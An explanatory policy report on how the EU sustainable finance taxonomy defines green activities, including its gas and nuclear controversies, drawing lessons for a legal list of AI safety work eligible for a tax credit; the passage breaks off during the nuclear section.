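# The EU sustainable finance taxonomy as a model for an official list of AI safety activities

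## How the EU taxonomy decides what is green, and why it bears on AI safety

The EU taxonomy is a legal classification of the economic activities that count as environmentally sustainable. It bears on AI policy because a government may want to reward work on AI safety, meaning work that makes artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause serious harm. Several American proposals would do so with a tax credit. The law creating such a credit has to state which work counts, how a company proves that it has done the work, and who may change the definition later. The EU has been answering the same questions about "green" activities since 2018.

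The classification is based on *Regulation (EU) 2020/852 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020). Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, had commercial as well as environmental motives. Some member states already had labels for green funds, but their definitions differed, so investors comparing funds across borders could not easily tell what the labels had in common. Loose definitions also allowed greenwashing, which means presenting an activity, company or fund as greener than it is. The European Commission, the EU's executive, calls the taxonomy a "market transparency tool" that helps direct investment to the activities most needed for the move to a climate-neutral economy.

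The law sets six environmental objectives: climate change mitigation (cutting greenhouse gases), climate change adaptation (coping with the warming that still occurs), the protection of water and marine resources, the circular economy, pollution prevention, and the protection of biodiversity and ecosystems. It classifies activities rather than companies, so a power company with ten wind farms and one coal plant reports what share of its business meets the tests instead of receiving an overall grade.

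### The four conditions

Under Article 3, an activity counts as environmentally sustainable only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It makes a substantial contribution to at least one of the six objectives.
- It does no significant harm (DNSH) to any of the others.
- The company that carries it out observes minimum safeguards on human rights, labour and business conduct.
- It complies with the technical screening criteria, the detailed conditions that the Commission writes activity by activity.

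An activity that significantly harms one of the taxonomy's objectives fails the harm test, however much it contributes to another. For example, an activity that significantly harms biodiversity fails no matter how much carbon it saves. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, describe the test as weighing harm against benefit, but the operative articles do not include this weighing.

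The list is also closed, because an activity cannot qualify, whatever its merits, unless the Commission has written technical screening criteria for it. The first criteria appeared in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2139* (2021), known as the Climate Delegated Act. The Commission postponed the criteria for agriculture because the EU was still negotiating its farm policy, so a farmer who had sharply cut the emissions from growing crops could not qualify on that ground.

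### A geothermal power plant, step by step

Suppose a company runs a plant that makes electricity from underground heat. It first looks for its activity in the Climate Delegated Act and finds an entry for building or operating plants that produce electricity from geothermal energy. The entry includes codes from NACE, the EU's statistical classification of industries, but these are only a guide, and the written description prevails if the two disagree. The plant fits the description, so it is eligible, which means only that the list describes its activity.

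The company then has to show that the plant makes a substantial contribution to climate change mitigation, which means it must emit less than 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour of electricity over its whole life cycle. Carbon dioxide equivalent converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The company may calculate the figure with the Commission's own method or with either of two international standards, and an independent third party must verify it.

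The company next goes through the DNSH criteria for each objective. For adaptation, water and biodiversity, it must meet common criteria that the Commission set out in appendices and reuses for many activities. For the circular economy, the entry is "N/A", so the company doesn't have to show anything. For pollution, there is a requirement specific to geothermal power. High-enthalpy systems, which draw on very hot underground fluid, need equipment that reduces emissions enough to respect EU air quality limits.

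The minimum safeguards apply to the company rather than the plant. The company must have procedures to keep its conduct in line with the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and the core conventions of the International Labour Organisation. Because the law requires procedures, the company's evidence will mostly be its policies and internal checks.

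If the plant meets all the criteria, it is aligned, and the company can count the plant's revenue and investment in the aligned share it reports. The gap between eligible and aligned activities can be wide in some industries and close to zero in others. Vestas' *EU Taxonomy*, a page explaining the Danish turbine maker's reporting, lists 99% of the company's 2025 revenue as aligned. The remaining 1% came from over-the-counter sales of spare parts, which Vestas judged ineligible because it found no entry that covered them. Spare parts for wind turbines are hardly bad for the climate, and an activity's absence from the list is not an official judgement that it does harm.

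Numerical limits such as the 100 grams are the best-known criteria, but the European Commission also used other kinds. A water company that renews its pipes can qualify by improving on its own record, for instance by cutting its energy use per cubic metre to at least 20% below its three-year average. Other criteria require a practice. A plant that digests sewage sludge, for example, must have a plan to monitor and minimise methane leaks. Some activities qualify largely by fitting a description, such as those involving equipment that lets users exchange renewable electricity. An AI safety list would probably rely on practices and descriptions far more than the taxonomy does, because AI risk has no common unit like the gram of carbon dioxide.

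### Who writes the criteria

Outside experts did much of the early drafting. A high-level group that the Commission convened in 2016 called for a classification system in January 2018, and the Commission adopted the idea in an action plan that March. A Technical Expert Group worked on the criteria from July 2018 to July 2020. For part of that time, Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the law that the criteria would serve.

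The drafting was fairly open. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021), the experts held two calls for public feedback and workshops with additional specialists, member states commented on the experts' report, and the Commission took comments on its own draft in November and December 2020. The experts only advised the Commission, which made the decisions, and an annex to the assessment covers the major points where the Commission's draft departed from their final recommendations.

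A permanent body, the Platform on Sustainable Finance, took over the advisory work in October 2020. Under the EU's regulation, its members are EU bodies such as the European Environment Agency and the European Investment Bank, representatives of business, finance and civil society, academics, and experts who sit in a personal capacity. The Commission chairs it and must publish its minutes. The Platform advises on criteria, analyses their likely costs and benefits, and helps the Commission sort through requests to add or revise activities. The Commission must consult the Platform before first setting criteria for an objective. A separate group of member state experts advises on whether the criteria and the Platform's approach to them are appropriate.

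The Commission then adopts the criteria as a delegated act, which contains detailed rules it makes under powers from an earlier law. It sends the act to Parliament and the Council at the same time. Either can block the act by objecting within four months, and either can extend that period by two months, but neither can amend the act. If neither objects, the act enters into force. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts, though acts already in force would stand.

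A member of Parliament who dislikes the criteria for one activity can object only by voting against the whole act, including the criteria for every other activity in it. Most of the influence over the criteria comes earlier, through the expert groups and the consultations on drafts.

The procedure also takes time. The regulation gave the Commission until 31 December 2020 to adopt the climate criteria, but it did not do so until 4 June 2021. The criteria appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, that December and applied from January 2022. The latest revision followed a similar procedure. Mondaq's *EU taxonomy overhaul*, a legal commentary, traces the draft to a call for evidence in November and December 2025 and to the Platform's recommendations. The Commission asked for comments on the draft in March 2026 and adopted the final text eight months later.

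### What Article 19 requires of the criteria

Article 19 of the regulation sets eleven requirements for the Commission's criteria. The criteria must rest on "conclusive scientific evidence" and the precautionary principle. They must respect technological neutrality, which means judging activities by their results instead of favouring one technology. They should contain numerical thresholds where possible, cover the life cycle of a product, build on existing EU law where appropriate, and treat activities within a sector equally if they contribute equally. They must take account of the risk of stranded assets, which are investments that lose their value early because the economy changes. They must be easy to use and verify. The Commission must review them regularly as science and technology develop.

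Each requirement is reasonable taken alone. Together they leave the Commission with choices that the text does not settle.

The same line of the article refers to both conclusive evidence and precaution, which are easy to reconcile only when the science is clear. When it is not, a supporter of an activity can argue that no conclusive evidence shows harm, and an opponent can reply that precaution is meant for such cases. The recitals favour the opponent, because they state that the precautionary principle should apply where scientific evaluation cannot determine a risk with sufficient certainty. However, they do not specify how much certainty is sufficient. This dispute would be common on an AI safety list, since the evidence for most safety methods is far from conclusive.

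The same article makes an exception to technological neutrality by barring power generation from solid fossil fuels, chiefly coal. A coal plant that captured nearly all its carbon and emitted less than 100 grams would still not qualify, while a geothermal plant with the same emissions could. There are good reasons for a flat ban, including that it is simple and hard to game, but it is a judgement about a technology.

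Ease of use conflicts most often with accuracy. The criteria for hydropower show how the European Commission handled this conflict. A hydropower plant qualifies if it runs on the flow of the river and has no artificial reservoir, if its power density exceeds 5 watts per square metre, or if its life-cycle emissions are below 100 grams per kilowatt-hour. An inspector can check the first two criteria from the plant's plans, but the third requires a specialised calculation and an outside verifier. A plant that meets either of the first two therefore counts as making a substantial contribution even if nobody has calculated its emissions. The Commission accepted that some criteria are too technical for investors to check, and it called for independent verification of those.

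Finally, regular review of the criteria can conflict with the concern about stranded assets. A power plant runs for decades, so if the Commission tightens a threshold five years after the plant opens, an investment that was aligned when it was made may no longer be. But the criteria will fall behind the technology if the Commission never tightens the threshold.

The Commission still says it is trying to satisfy both sides. It promised to make the criteria "easier to understand and use" while keeping their "robustness and environmental ambition" when it announced a revision of them in November 2026, according to Sustainability Online's *European Commission announces simplification of EU taxonomy criteria* (2026).

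### Transitional and enabling activities

The regulation has one legal category for activities that matter for the climate but aren't clean themselves, and another for activities that matter only because of what they make possible elsewhere.

A transitional activity, under Article 10(2), is one for which no technologically and economically feasible low-carbon alternative exists yet. The category applies only to climate change mitigation. The activity must fit a path that limits warming to 1.5°C, and its emissions must match the best performance in its sector. It must also not hold back low-carbon alternatives or lock in carbon-intensive assets, meaning equipment so long-lived that it would go on emitting after cleaner options arrive. The text is not wholly consistent about how low emissions must be, because a recital contains an easier standard, emissions "substantially lower than the sector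 or industry average". For manufacturing, the European Commission took the stricter reading and aimed for thresholds that only the best performers in each sector could reach. The Commission must review the criteria for transitional activities at least every three years, since the case for admitting them weakens as alternatives become practical.

Under Article 16, an enabling activity directly enables other activities to make a substantial contribution. It must not lock in assets that undermine long-term environmental goals, and must have a substantial positive environmental impact over its life cycle. Electricity grids are a clear example, because a grid's climate value depends on what it connects. Under the Climate Delegated Act, grid equipment can qualify if it belongs to the interconnected European system. Equipment in other systems can qualify if more than 67% of newly connected generating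 capacity over five years is below the 100-gram limit, or if the system's average emissions are below that limit. A line built solely to connect a power plant above the limit does not qualify.

Much AI safety work is more like an electricity grid than a power plant, because its effect depends on how others use it. A tool for inspecting a model's inner workings prevents harm only when a developer uses it and acts on the result, and the same tool may help the developer build a more capable model.

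### The main acts, 2020 to 2026

- June 2020: the Taxonomy Regulation, published on 22 June and in force from 12 July.
- June 2021: the Climate Delegated Act, with criteria for mitigation and adaptation. It applied from January 2022.
- July 2021: the Disclosures Delegated Act, on how companies report their eligible and aligned activities.
- July 2022: publication of the Complementary Climate Delegated Act, which added certain gas and nuclear activities. It applied from January 2023.
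- June 2023: the Environmental Delegated Act, with criteria for the other four objectives, and additions to the climate criteria. Both applied from January 2024.
- July 2025: a first simplification of the reporting rules and of some criteria. A&O Shearman's *Delegated regulation to simplify EU taxonomy reporting and screening criteria* (2026), a law firm's notice, dates its publication to 8 January 2026. It entered into force on 28 January and applied retrospectively from the start of that year, according to another firm's note, HSF Kramer's *Omnibus update EU taxonomy delegated act enters into force*.
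- 26 November 2026: a broader revision of the criteria, which the Commission announced in the European Commission's *Commission adopts amended criteria to simplify the EU taxonomy* (2026). Parliament and the Council were still examining it in early December. Reports differ on the start date: The Brussels Times' *EU taxonomy overhaul clears €1.2 trillion in green investments for scrutiny* (2026) has the changes applying once the scrutiny period ends, while Kommersant's *Еврокомиссия упростила критерии таксономии ЕС* (2026) gives 2028.

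### A reporting rule and a payment rule

The taxonomy differs most from an AI safety tax credit in its purpose, which is chiefly disclosure. Companies within its scope must publish the share of their turnover, capital expenditure and operating expenditure that is aligned with the taxonomy. Sellers of green funds must state what percentage of the fund's investments is aligned, and sellers of most other funds must state that the investments do not take the EU criteria into account. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify transparency rules for sustainable financial products* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council agreed on 19 November 2026 to revise the separate disclosure regulation on which these fund rules build. Nobody has to invest in aligned activities, and a company can truthfully report zero without breaking any rule.

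A recital to the EU regulation suggests that the taxonomy could serve as a basis for other economic and regulatory measures, and some guidance on public spending already refers to it. The guidance for the EU's Social Climate Fund, for example, has a section on activities that meet the taxonomy's criteria. The legislators were more careful about tax. Article 27 exempts certain older tax incentive schemes for green financial products from having to use the taxonomy's definition, and a recital adds that this exemption does not change how tax powers are divided between the EU and its members.

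Tying a tax credit to the definition gives companies a stronger motive to stretch it, and a false claim then takes public money rather than misleading investors. The 100-gram threshold also matters more, because a plant at 99 grams receives a payment and a plant at 101 grams does not.

A tax credit also raises the question of additionality, which is whether the credit pays for work that would not have happened without it. None of the taxonomy's four conditions tests for this. The Brussels Times reports that companies have put €1.2 trillion of capital investment into aligned activities since 2021, but that total includes investment they would have made anyway. This is not a problem for disclosure. Vestas would build wind turbines without a taxonomy, and an investor still learns something true from the 99% figure. But a tax credit based on that figure would mostly pay Vestas for work it would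 have done anyway.

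## Fossil gas: an exception to a numerical limit

The 100-gram limit for geothermal plants comes from a general limit on electricity generation, and the experts who proposed it in March 2020 expected it to exclude ordinary gas plants. A typical new gas-fired plant emits about 350 grams per kilowatt-hour from its chimney, not counting the methane that leaks from wells and pipelines. In March 2022 the Commission adopted criteria that let some plants above the limit qualify if they replace coal or oil plants and their owners commit to changing fuel by the end of 2035.

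### Where the 100 grams came from

The Technical Expert Group on Sustainable Finance advised the Commission before the Platform existed. Its final report, *Taxonomy* (2020), requires an investment to fit the EU's path of falling emissions for its whole economic life, because power plants last so long that one cleaner than today's grid may be among the dirtiest on the grid of 2045.

In a technical annex, the Technical Expert Group on Sustainable Finance turned this principle into a number:

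1. The experts took past power sector emissions and electricity demand from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.
2. They projected emissions forward, with a 43% cut by 2030, in line with the EU's commitment at the time, and then a straight line down to zero in 2050. For demand, they used an EU scenario from 2016.
3. They divided each year's emissions by that year's demand. The result is the average emissions per kilowatt-hour that the EU's targets allow in that year.
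4. They averaged these yearly figures over 40 years from the year a plant opens, because most plants need a major refit by then.
5. They took the lowest result for the five years from 2020, to spare investors a new limit every year, and rounded it to the nearest 5 grams.

As a simplified example, suppose the allowed average starts at 300 grams and falls in a straight line to zero over 26 years. It averages 150 grams over those years and stays at zero for the last 14 years of a plant's 40-year life, so the 40-year average is 97.5 grams. A plant that opens five years later starts from a lower figure and spends five more years at zero, so its limit would be about 64 grams. For this reason the experts recommended lowering the limit every five years, towards zero in 2050. The Commission's later gas criteria include the 100-gram limit but no timetable for lowering it.

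The limit follows from a political target, so "science-based", as supporters often call it, is not quite exact. The EU chose to reach net zero by 2050, and the experts worked out what that choice implies for a new power plant. They also had to settle some conventions, such as the 40-year life. Anyone who accepts the target and the conventions can check the arithmetic, which makes the limit hard to change without giving a reason.

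Solar, wind and tidal plants don't have to calculate their life-cycle emissions, because those emissions are well below the limit. A slide presentation from the Climate Bonds Initiative (2020), a non-profit that promotes green bonds, also lists exemptions for concentrated solar power, existing hydropower and geothermal plants in the EU, and improvements to hydropower plants that do not enlarge the reservoir. New hydropower and geothermal plants, bioenergy and fossil fuels all need the calculation. Some commenters on the experts' work objected that the exemptions were not neutral between technologies. The experts kept them, subject to regular review as the limit falls.

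The experts wanted physical measurements of methane leaks from the well to the power plant. They concluded that a gas plant could qualify if it captured and stored its carbon, but that an ordinary one could not.

The Climate Delegated Act also sets a higher threshold, treating direct emissions above 270 grams as significant harm to the climate. That figure was roughly the average for European power plants when the Climate Bonds Initiative's *7 key points about the EU Taxonomy's 100g emissions threshold* appeared in February 2021, and a plant above the average pushes it up. Under this scheme, a plant between 100 and 270 grams neither makes a substantial contribution nor does significant harm.

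### Ten governments and a postponement

Several governments objected to the treatment of gas before the Commission had published any criteria. A May 2020 letter made the case for gas as a transition fuel, according to the trade publication Natural Gas World. The Commission still kept the 100-gram limit in the draft it published on 20 November 2020.

On 18 December, the last day of the public consultation, ten governments sent the Commission a joint paper. Energynomics, a Romanian energy news site, lists them as Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Malta, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. They wanted to keep the option of using gas as a transition fuel and of producing hydrogen from sources other than renewables, and Poland was the most vocal among them.

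The Commission then postponed the rules. European Business Review attributes the delay to the ten governments, which threatened to veto the draft because they thought its gas limits were too strict. In Euractiv's *Brussels postponed green finance rules after 10 EU states wielded veto* (2021), the Commission's spokesperson said instead that officials needed time to assess the large number of replies. Both explanations may be true. The ten governments could not have blocked the act alone, since the Council can reject a delegated act only with a reinforced majority of some 20 governments. But they already made up half that number, and the Commission had reason to worry that others might join them.

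In March 2021 Reuters saw a new draft that would have admitted some gas plants under strict conditions. Supporters and opponents of gas both objected. More than 200 scientists, finance experts and campaigners urged the Commission to keep gas out, European Business Review reported, while nine countries, including at least seven of the ten from December, signed a paper against the new proposal. The Commission then removed gas from the first act, the Climate Delegated Act. It adopted that act in June without criteria for gas or nuclear power and promised a separate act for both.

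### The lobbying

Reclaim Finance, a campaign group that opposes fossil fuel financing, used the EU's transparency register to estimate the scale of the lobbying. Agence Europe's *Lobbying around EU sustainable finance taxonomy in full swing* (2020) reports that the group found 189 gas and nuclear organisations, which together had 825 lobbyists and spent €71.4 million to €86.6 million a year on influencing EU decisions. EU officials met lobbyists from the two industries at least 310 times between January 2018 and July 2020. Agence Europe's *EU taxonomy, NGO Reclaim Finance exposes lobbying by gas and nuclear sectors* (2021) reports a later count, for gas alone, of 323 meetings with European officials in the 17 months to May 2021, or more than one every two days.

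Other counts are much lower. An analyst at InfluenceMap, a non-profit that tracks corporate lobbying, told Sustainable Investor that gas companies logged 52 meetings with the Commission over 2020 and 2021. The difference probably depends on whether a count includes trade associations as well as companies, and other officials as well as the Commission. The spending figures cover all of the organisations' EU lobbying, not just their lobbying on the taxonomy.

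Abnett and Jessop reported for Reuters in 2020 that gas and nuclear companies felt excluded from the expert group that had proposed the criteria. All four gas and nuclear lobby groups they interviewed had applied to join the new Platform.

The economist Georg Zachmann, in Bruegel's *Europe's sustainable taxonomy is a sideshow* (2022), estimates that green projects borrow at interest rates only 0.01 to 0.2 percentage points lower than others. At the top of that range, the owner of a gas plant that cost €1 billion would save €2 million a year, about what a €1 rise in the price of a tonne of carbon would cost the same plant. Zachmann thinks the industries were really fighting over later uses of the list. Public banks might give priority to the activities on it, and legislators might refer to it in decisions on state aid or recovery spending. An AI safety list would determine who receives public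 money as soon as it took effect.

None of these counts proves that lobbying changed the criteria. Ten governments wanted much the same thing as the gas companies, and governments have a formal say in the process.

### The draft of 31 December 2021

The Commission sent its new draft to the Platform on New Year's Eve and asked for comments by 12 January. Agence Europe's *EU taxonomy, 'Platform on Sustainable Finance' forced to change its response* reports that the Platform's chair, Nathan Fabian, announced that members would have to comment individually because they had no time to reach a consensus. The Commission later extended the deadline to 21 January, and the Platform managed to produce a joint summary that recorded its disagreements.

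The draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of XXX amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2139* (2021), kept the 100-gram limit and added an alternative for plants with a construction permit by the end of 2030. Such a plant could either emit up to 270 grams per kilowatt-hour directly or stay within an emissions budget of 550 kilograms a year for each kilowatt of capacity, averaged over 20 years. It had to replace a plant that burned solid or liquid fossil fuel, usually coal. Its owner also needed plans or commitments to switch to renewable or low-carbon gas in steps, with at least 30% from 2026, at least 55% from 2030 and 100% by the end of 2035.

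The Commission prepared no impact assessment for the gas criteria and held no open consultation on them. It argued that it had already assessed and consulted on most of these activities for the Climate Delegated Act, whose 2020 draft drew 46,591 responses, and that publishing the gas draft early could have moved markets. The first argument is weak for the emissions budget, because the 2020 draft had a limit of 100 grams and the act contained no other limit measured per kilowatt of capacity.

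### The Platform's reply

The Platform on Sustainable Finance's *Response to the Complementary Delegated Act* (2022) recommends deleting the alternative and keeping only the 100-gram limit. Most members saw a serious risk to the taxonomy as a whole.

The Commission now proposed to treat 270 grams, the existing limit for significant harm, as evidence of a substantial contribution. The figure also covered only direct emissions, so it left out methane leaks and the emissions from making low-carbon gases. A plant that used the 550-kilogram budget could exceed 270 grams, and so pass the contribution test while failing the existing harm limit.

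The Platform also thought the Commission had changed the meaning of a transitional activity. Under the regulation, an activity can be transitional only if it has no feasible low-carbon alternative. Under the draft, it could qualify if alternatives did not exist "at a sufficient scale", which is an easier condition to meet. A transitional activity must also match the best performance in its sector, and the two disagreed about which sector that was. The Platform took it to be energy, where wind and solar power are cheap and plentiful, while the Commission appeared to compare gas plants with other gas plants.

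The draft also compared gas plants with the coal plants they replaced, whereas other criteria in the taxonomy measure an activity's own performance. European coal plants with a total capacity of 59 gigawatts were already due to close by 2035, so some of the closures that could be credited to gas plants would have happened anyway. The draft included no test for this problem, known as additionality.

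Investors had the more practical worry that a plant would count as aligned from the start, while its improvements would not be due until 2026, 2030 and 2035. If the plant later missed them, nobody could reclassify the money already invested in it and counted as green.

The Platform modelled a plant that kept to the timetable, assuming that low-carbon gas cuts emissions by 70% compared with fossil gas. Emissions from the most efficient gas plant known would fall from 316 grams at the start to 250 in 2026, 194 in 2030 and 95 in 2036. Although 95 grams is below today's limit, the Platform concluded that even this plant would not count as green after 2036, because it projected that the limit would fall to 7 grams by then, in line with the expert group's analysis. That finding is the most open to dispute, since the Commission had not adopted any such reduction. The finding about the early years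 doesn't depend on the projection, because both 316 and 350 grams exceed the existing harm limit of 270.

The Platform was not unanimous. Some members interpreted the regulation as including activities that help the transition by reducing their own impact, and found the Commission's approach useful. A few argued that an activity can fail the test of no significant harm without doing significant harm.

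Most of the critics did not want to stop gas plants from being built. The Platform was preparing a proposal for an "amber" category between green and harmful, which could have covered investments to bring a plant below 270 grams. Fabian said that gas might have a role in the transition but did not belong in the green taxonomy, Genicot reports in *EU taxonomy, Platform on Sustainable Finance chairman deplores clear abandonment*.

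### What the Commission adopted

The final criteria are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1214* (2022), usually called the Complementary Climate Delegated Act. A gas-fired power plant can still qualify with life-cycle emissions below 100 grams. Otherwise it needs a construction permit by 31 December 2030 and must meet all of these conditions:

- Its direct emissions are below 270 grams per kilowatt-hour, or its annual direct emissions average no more than 550 kilograms per kilowatt of capacity over 20 years.
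- Renewable sources cannot generate the power it is meant to replace. The company must publish a comparison with the best renewable alternative and consult stakeholders on it.
- It replaces a high-emitting plant that burns solid or liquid fossil fuel, and its capacity is at most 15% larger.
- Its design allows it to burn renewable or low-carbon gas, and it switches completely by 31 December 2035, under a verifiable plan that the company's management has approved.
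- The replacement cuts emissions by at least 55% over the lifetime of the new capacity.
- If the country still burns coal for energy, its government has committed to phasing coal out.

An independent verifier must publish a yearly report and send it to the Commission. The report certifies the plant's direct emissions and assesses whether the plant is on a "credible trajectory" to meet the 20-year average and to change fuel on time. The Commission may send the operator an opinion in response, and must consider the reports when it reviews the criteria. The act contains no penalty for a plant that falls behind.

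The PRI, an investor association, judged that the criteria had not changed materially since December. The comparison with renewables, the rules on the verifier's independence and the yearly check on the fuel switch were new or stricter. But the Commission had removed the requirements for 30% low-carbon gas in 2026 and 55% in 2030. These were the only dated steps before 2035, and the Platform's modelling had relied on them. Without them, a plant that meets the other conditions can run entirely on fossil gas until the end of 2035.

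### A plant that emits 350 grams

The Platform used a figure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, for the typical emissions of a modern gas plant. Such a plant cannot meet the 270-gram limit if it burns only fossil gas, so its owner would probably choose the emissions budget.

The budget allows 550 kilograms a year for each kilowatt of capacity. A plant that emits 350 grams per kilowatt-hour can therefore run at full power for about 1,570 of the year's 8,760 hours. That makes it a backup plant for when there is little wind or sun, which is useful on a grid with a lot of renewable power.

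The limit is an average over 20 years, so a plant can emit up to 11,000 kilograms of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt of capacity over that period, and its owner can decide when.

| Hours at full power per year | Emissions per kilowatt per year | Time until the 20-year budget runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,570 | 550 kg | 20 years |
| 3,000 | 1,050 kg | 10.5 years |
| 5,000 | 1,750 kg | 6.3 years |
| 7,000 | 2,450 kg | 4.5 years |

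Suppose the plant opens in January 2027 and runs for 5,000 hours a year. It would use up its emissions budget in April 2033, more than two and a half years before the deadline for changing fuel. Burning any more fossil gas would then put it over the limit on its 20-year average. The owner could close the plant or switch early to a fuel such as hydrogen, which releases no carbon dioxide when it burns. Under the criteria, the plant's direct emissions would then be zero, even if making the hydrogen caused large emissions elsewhere.

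Before 2033, the plant can be aligned while emitting 350 grams per kilowatt-hour for more than half the hours of the year. A verifier who reviews it in 2029 has to judge whether its plan for operating hours and fuel purchases is credible. If there is too little affordable hydrogen in 2033, the plant will already have released most of the emissions.

The European Commission said that the budget should give similar results to the 270-gram limit over 20 years. This is true for a plant that runs about 2,040 hours a year, because 2,040 hours at 270 grams per kilowatt-hour comes to 550 kilograms per kilowatt, the yearly average under the budget. For a plant that runs more, the budget is stricter. A 270-gram plant that runs 5,000 hours a year emits 1,350 kilograms per kilowatt, nearly two and a half times that average, and the 270-gram limit doesn't cap its total emissions. The budget's weakness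 is that it lets a plant emit more in the early years and cut back later.

### The Commission's case

The Commission explained its reasons in a set of questions and answers on 2 February 2022, which EUbusiness' *EU Taxonomy Complementary Climate Delegated Act covering certain nuclear and gas activities* (2022) reproduces. Its main argument was that some member states still depended on coal and could not quickly replace all of it with renewables, while replacing a coal plant with a gas plant cuts emissions soon. The capacity rule prevents companies from using the exception to expand much. Many respondents to the 2020 consultation had asked for criteria that took account of countries' different starting points.

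The Commission also cited security of supply. In its modelling of a path in line with the Paris Agreement, gas provided 22% of the EU's gross energy consumption in 2030 and 9% in 2050, by which time all gas plants would need to capture their carbon. Gas plants would increasingly support wind and solar power by keeping the supply stable. Three weeks after the Commission presented the act, Russia invaded Ukraine. The war made securing the electricity supply more urgent, but it also made new gas plants look riskier.

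Finally, the Commission pointed out that nobody had to invest in gas. Companies must report their gas activities separately, in standard tables that show which are aligned with the taxonomy, which are eligible but not aligned, and which are not eligible. Investors who want to avoid gas can use these tables to identify it.

The coal argument is the strongest of these, but it supports a policy of replacing coal more than it does the green label. A gas plant can be the best choice available in a coal region and still emit three times the limit for a substantial contribution. The amber category would have let the Commission acknowledge both facts. The Commission replied that the climate crisis was too urgent to wait for a new category and that it should make full use of the existing law. Emde (2025), in *Strengthening EU Participatory Governance*, a policy brief for the Egmont Institute in Brussels,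 writes that the Commission ignored the Platform's advice "without justification". This goes a little too far, since the Commission did give a reason. The brief's criticism of the deadline, which left the Platform little time to do its job, is more persuasive.

The separate tables deal with part of the greenwashing problem, because they stop a company from hiding gas inside a single green percentage. But investors still have to read the tables, and a label is supposed to save them from checking such details. The Platform had asked the Commission to let companies count only some of their spending on improvements as aligned, and not the revenue of a plant still above the limit. As the PRI noted, the final rules let companies count revenue as well as capital and operating expenditure.

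Both supporters and opponents of including gas can argue that the taxonomy obliges nobody to invest, since leaving gas out would not have stopped anyone from building a gas plant. In *That inedible dish called the EU Taxonomy*, the campaign group Transport & Environment considered the changes to the list unnecessary for this reason and blamed them on lobbyists. Before the draft appeared, thirteen former members of the expert group had warned that a looser limit would damage the taxonomy's scientific credibility, according to Agence Europe's *Around 15 former members of expert group on sustainable finance warn of...*

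### The vote of 6 July 2022

The Commission formally adopted the act on 9 March 2022, and the Council did not object. Opposition in Parliament had been building since January, when *S&D comments on draft Taxonomy Complementary Delegated Act* (2022) criticised the "very broad thresholds" for gas and the inclusion of nuclear power. The S&D Group, Parliament's social democrats, wanted a taxonomy "beyond public reproach". In June, the committees for economic affairs and the environment recommended that Parliament reject the act.

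On 6 July, 278 members voted to reject it, 328 voted against rejection and 33 abstained. Rejection needed 353 votes, an absolute majority of Parliament's members, so the motion would have failed even if everyone who abstained had supported it.

Parliament's vote does not show what members thought of the gas criteria alone, because the Commission had put gas and nuclear power in one act. A member who supported nuclear power but opposed gas had to accept both or reject both. Separate acts would have shown Parliament's view of the gas criteria more clearly, and the result might have been different.

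The environmental law group ClientEarth (2022) asked the Commission that September to review the act, arguing that it exceeded the Commission's powers and did not ensure that gas plants do no significant harm. Austria challenged the act in the EU's General Court, which dismissed the case in 2025.

### How much gas has qualified

Individual companies have had to fill in the gas tables since the act took effect in January 2023, but there does not appear to be a published total for the whole EU. The €1.2 trillion of aligned investment since 2021 covers all activities, so it does not show how much went to gas.

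It is still unclear how much gas has qualified. If very little has, the Commission can say that its conditions are as strict as it promised, but the exception would have done little to replace coal. If a lot has, the plants' fuel plans for 2035 matter a great deal. The first real test of those plans is still years away.

An AI safety list would attract many entries that depend on later improvement. A developer might seek a credit for a monitoring tool it plans to install next year, or for research meant to make a model safe after release. The gas criteria are a reason to pay for such work when the improvement is made, rather than when the company promises it. If legislators want to pay earlier, they could set dated steps that begin in the first year and require the company to repay the credit if it misses them. A credit has an advantage here over a green label that investors have already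 relied on, because a tax authority can recover the money.

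## Nuclear power: judging rare and long-lasting harm

The act that admitted some gas plants also admitted nuclear power, but the argument over nuclear concerned a different test. A reactor emits almost no greenhouse gases while it runs, so few people doubted that nuclear power could make a substantial contribution to climate change mitigation. Critics said it failed the "do no significant harm" (DNSH) test. A severe accident, however unlikely, can force people to leave a region for decades, and the most radioactive waste must stay isolated for roughly 100,000 years.

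Unlike emissions from a chimney, the performance of a nuclear waste store in the distant future can't be measured. The worst nuclear accidents are so rare that estimates of their frequency have to come from models. The Commission therefore had to decide what kind of evidence could settle whether nuclear power does significant harm.

### Why the first expert group could not decide

The Technical Expert Group, which proposed the 100-gram limit, also examined nuclear power in its March 2020 report. It called the evidence for nuclear power's contribution to climate goals "extensive and clear", according to a Commission request for advice attached to the *Opinion of the Group of Experts referred to in Article 31* (2021). But it could not conclude that the nuclear value chain, from uranium mine to final waste store, does no significant harm to the taxonomy's other environmental objectives over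 the timescales involved.

Waste was a large part of the problem. Spent fuel and other high-level waste contain most of the radioactivity that a reactor leaves behind. No country was operating a permanent store for this waste, so the experts had to rely on designs and models rather than an operating record.

They did not find that nuclear power causes significant harm, but an activity has to pass the taxonomy's harm test to count as green, so their doubt was enough to keep nuclear power out of their recommendations. The regulation also makes doubt about waste unusually hard to dismiss. Without setting a minimum probability, Article 17 says that an activity significantly harms the circular economy if the long-term disposal of its waste "may" cause significant and long-term harm to the environment.

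Parliament and the Council had left the decision on nuclear power to the Commission. The decision had become more important by the time the experts reported, because officials expected the taxonomy to guide much of the spending from the EU's new budget and its pandemic recovery fund.

### The Joint Research Centre's report

The Commission asked its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), to review possible harm across the whole nuclear life cycle and to assess long-term waste disposal separately. The JRC delivered its *Technical assessment of nuclear energy* in March 2021, about three months late.

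For many kinds of harm, the JRC compared nuclear power with energy technologies already in the taxonomy. *JRC concludes nuclear does not cause significant harm* (2021), an article from SNETP, a European nuclear research platform, quotes the JRC's main conclusion that there is "no science-based evidence that nuclear energy does more harm" to health or the environment than those technologies.

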